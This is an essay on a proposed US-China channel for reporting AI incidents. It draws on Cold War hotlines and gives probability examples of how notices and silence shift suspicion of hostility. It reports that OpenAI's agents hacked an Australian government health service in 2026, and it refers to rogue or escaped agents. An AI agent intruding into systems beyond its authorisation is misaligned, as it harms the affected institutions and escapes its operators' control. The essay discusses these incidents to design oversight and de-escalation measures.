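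Something similar happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government health service. Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) reports that the hack took place in June, but OpenAI discovered it only in August and told Australia in September. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked what would happen if the next American agent hacked a Chinese website.

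### What to settle before an incident

| Question | A workable answer | What can go wrong without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Which events do the parties report?** | A written list of examples, such as any unauthorised entry into the other state's critical infrastructure | Each side reports only what it considers serious |
| **How fast?** | A short first notice within six hours of discovery, with details later | The receiver can't tell a late notice from a refusal |
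| **Who sends and receives the notice?** | Named offices, on duty at all hours, that can reach the head of government | The notice reaches someone who can't stop a retaliation |
| **What evidence comes with it?** | The agent's activity logs and proof that the sender has shut it down | An attacker can send the same message |
| **What does the receiver hold off from doing?** | Counterattacks and public accusations, for a fixed period | The sender gains little by reporting |

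The receiver should stay free to defend itself during that period, for instance by disconnecting the affected computers. Otherwise a hostile state could attack, call it an accident and use the delay to do more damage. The period should also be short, and end automatically unless the sender provides the promised evidence.

The Australian case exposes a gap in the second row. A government can't report an incident it hasn't heard about, so a six-hour deadline between governments does little good if a company takes two months to notice a breach. Each government therefore needs domestic rules that make developers monitor their agents and report escapes quickly. A developer that expects to be punished for reporting will be slower to report, just as a country may be slow to report an outbreak.

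### What a notice tells the receiver

In an example with invented numbers, B detects an intrusion that it thinks is 60% likely to be hostile. A sends a notice calling the intrusion an accident after 80% of real accidents. It also sends this notice after 30% of hostile acts, as a cover story.

Out of 100 such intrusions, 60 are hostile and 40 are accidents. A sends a notice after 18 of the hostile ones and 32 of the accidents. A notice therefore lowers the probability of hostility from 60% to 36% (18 of 50), and the absence of one raises it to 84% (42 of 50).

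| Case | Accidents followed by a notice | Hostile acts followed by a notice | Chance of hostility after a notice | Chance of hostility after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Example above** | 80% | 30% | 36% | 84% |
| **A misses many of its own accidents** | 40% | 30% | 53% | 64% |
| **Attackers always send a notice** | 80% | 100% | 65% | 0% |
| **A notice must include evidence that is hard to fake** | 80% | 10% | 16% | 87% |

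In the third row, a notice gives no reassurance, because attackers are more likely to send one than victims of accidents are. Silence would then prove that the intrusion was an accident, though no government should rely on that. The fourth row shows why evidence matters, because an attacker would be less willing than the victim of an accident to hand over logs and shut the agent down.

Whether a notice changes what B does depends on how sure B must be of hostility before it retaliates. If B's threshold is 50%, it would retaliate without a channel, but in the first row a notice prevents this. If its threshold is 30%, it retaliates with or without a notice, and if its threshold is 90%, it holds back either way. The channel in the first row affects only governments with thresholds between 36% and 84%.

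B also has to know when to start treating silence as a bad sign. If A's notices arrive at a steady rate over 24 hours, silence raises the probability of hostility to 63% after six hours, 68% after 12 and 84% after 24. Without an agreed deadline, a nervous government might treat six hours of silence as seriously as 24.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a long message from Khrushchev took roughly half a day to reach Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried typed text rather than speech, which reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. Operators tested it every hour.

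The hotline was most useful when one side was about to do something that the other would see and might misread. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American aircraft headed towards it. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could have taken this for an American intervention. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Nobody can show that this message prevented a clash, but it was quick, and the Soviets could check it against what the aircraft did.

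People can still lie over a fast line. In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue.

The hotline began without a list of events to report. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, and interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. The 1971 agreement is a better model for an AI warning channel than the hotline alone because it specified which events officials should report.

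A channel also needs someone willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

### Able Archer and the limits of reassurance

In November 1983, NATO ran an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. The Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level.

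Historians still disagree about how close this came to war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the White House, concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. A 1984 American intelligence estimate had concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, who has studied Soviet and Eastern European records, also argues that they never feared an imminent attack. The evidence for the aircraft alert is much stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders expected a nuclear strike, so the case is a poor basis for estimating how often exercises nearly start wars.

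Whichever view is right, a message on the hotline might not have helped much. Soviet planners worried that NATO would use an exercise to hide preparations for a real attack. NATO would have called it an exercise in either case, so they would have had little reason to believe the message. The Americans also didn't know about this fear at the time, so they couldn't have set out to calm it.

Observers can provide reassurance that statements alone can't. In 1986 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and most European states agreed in Stockholm to announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead and to invite observers to the largest. Those rules depended mainly on the number of troops involved, so they would probably not have covered a headquarters exercise like Able Archer. An AI warning channel could have the same weakness if its rules covered only incidents above a certain size.

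### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism". It would cover AI incidents that could affect national security, according to AP's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that warnings could cover rogue AI systems anywhere in the world and autonomous actions that the other side might mistake for an attack.

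Trump and Xi agreed to the channel in Washington later that week, along with a dialogue whose next session was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. China's foreign ministry referred to "AI incidents", while the White House referred to "SI incidents", after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The two terms probably mean the same thing, but the operating rules will need one definition.

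CBS News reported that both governments also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. An AI agent's intrusion could look like a military operation, so officials will need to know which channel to use. Otherwise, a warning could arrive on one channel while commanders are watching the other.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other. The channel has no enforcement or verification, which makes it easier to agree on but also means a government can ignore an alert, or fail to send one, without breaking a binding obligation.

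On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary didn't list this exchange.

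Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The article doesn't mention the incident channel. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared that week.

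On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The same day, Bessent described an understanding between the leaders about human involvement in military decisions. It was not in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

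| Question | Public position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Definition of an incident** | "Serious" incidents involving either side's models, in Bessent's account, with no agreed list or threshold |
| **Staffing** | Neither government has said who would run the channel |
| **Speed** | Bessent wants swift notice, but neither side has announced a deadline |
| **Follow-up** | Neither side has said what should happen after an alert |
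| **The November dialogue** | Neither government had announced a separate date by 17 November, and accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't say whether it counted as the session |

The governments may have settled some of this in private, and only their own officials need to know the procedures. But two months after the agreement, there was no public sign that the channel was working. The hardest part to agree on may be what evidence to share, because the logs that would make a notice convincing could reveal how an American system works. In September Trump said of American AI that he was "not looking to open it up" to China.

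### When the two sides disagree about what is serious

Actors with different risk thresholds also disagree about what deserves a report. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's hold on power as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore want a warning about an American AI agent that spreads political material in China, which Washington might not consider an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

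Such a disagreement can make silence after an accident look hostile. Suppose B expects A to report 80% of its accidents, but A counts fewer of them as serious and reports only 40%. When A stays silent, B puts the chance of hostility at 84%, although the correct figure is 64%. If B's threshold for retaliation is 70%, it retaliates because it misunderstood A's reporting rule.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals from two researchers in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled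 cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems.

Agreed examples would be more useful to a duty officer than a general definition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA, says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. The two governments could begin with cases like these:

| Test case | What the governments have to decide |
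|---|---|
| An agent enters a private government database but takes nothing | Is entry enough, or does there have to be damage? |
| Someone steals an advanced model | Must its owner admit the theft to a rival? |
| An AI system causes a sharp fall in share prices | Does economic harm count? |
| A laboratory finds that an unreleased model can attack power grids | Is this an incident if nothing has happened yet? |
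| An agent interferes with a nuclear command network | Can a notice arrive before the other side has to respond? |

In an exercise, each team would separately write down whether it would report each case, how soon, and what it would do if it received the report. The teams would then compare answers. They might still disagree about the share-price case, but B would know not to expect a notice about such a case and wouldn't treat silence as evidence of an attack.

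The last case needs a timed exercise. Jiang warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for humans to intervene, and a hotline is no help if B's defensive systems strike back before anyone reads the message. If a notice takes 40 minutes to reach someone with authority during the exercise, the two sides have to speed up the process or program their systems to wait at least that long before counterattacking. They should also announce each exercise through the channel beforehand and use only simulated attacks, so that nobody mistakes it for a real incident.
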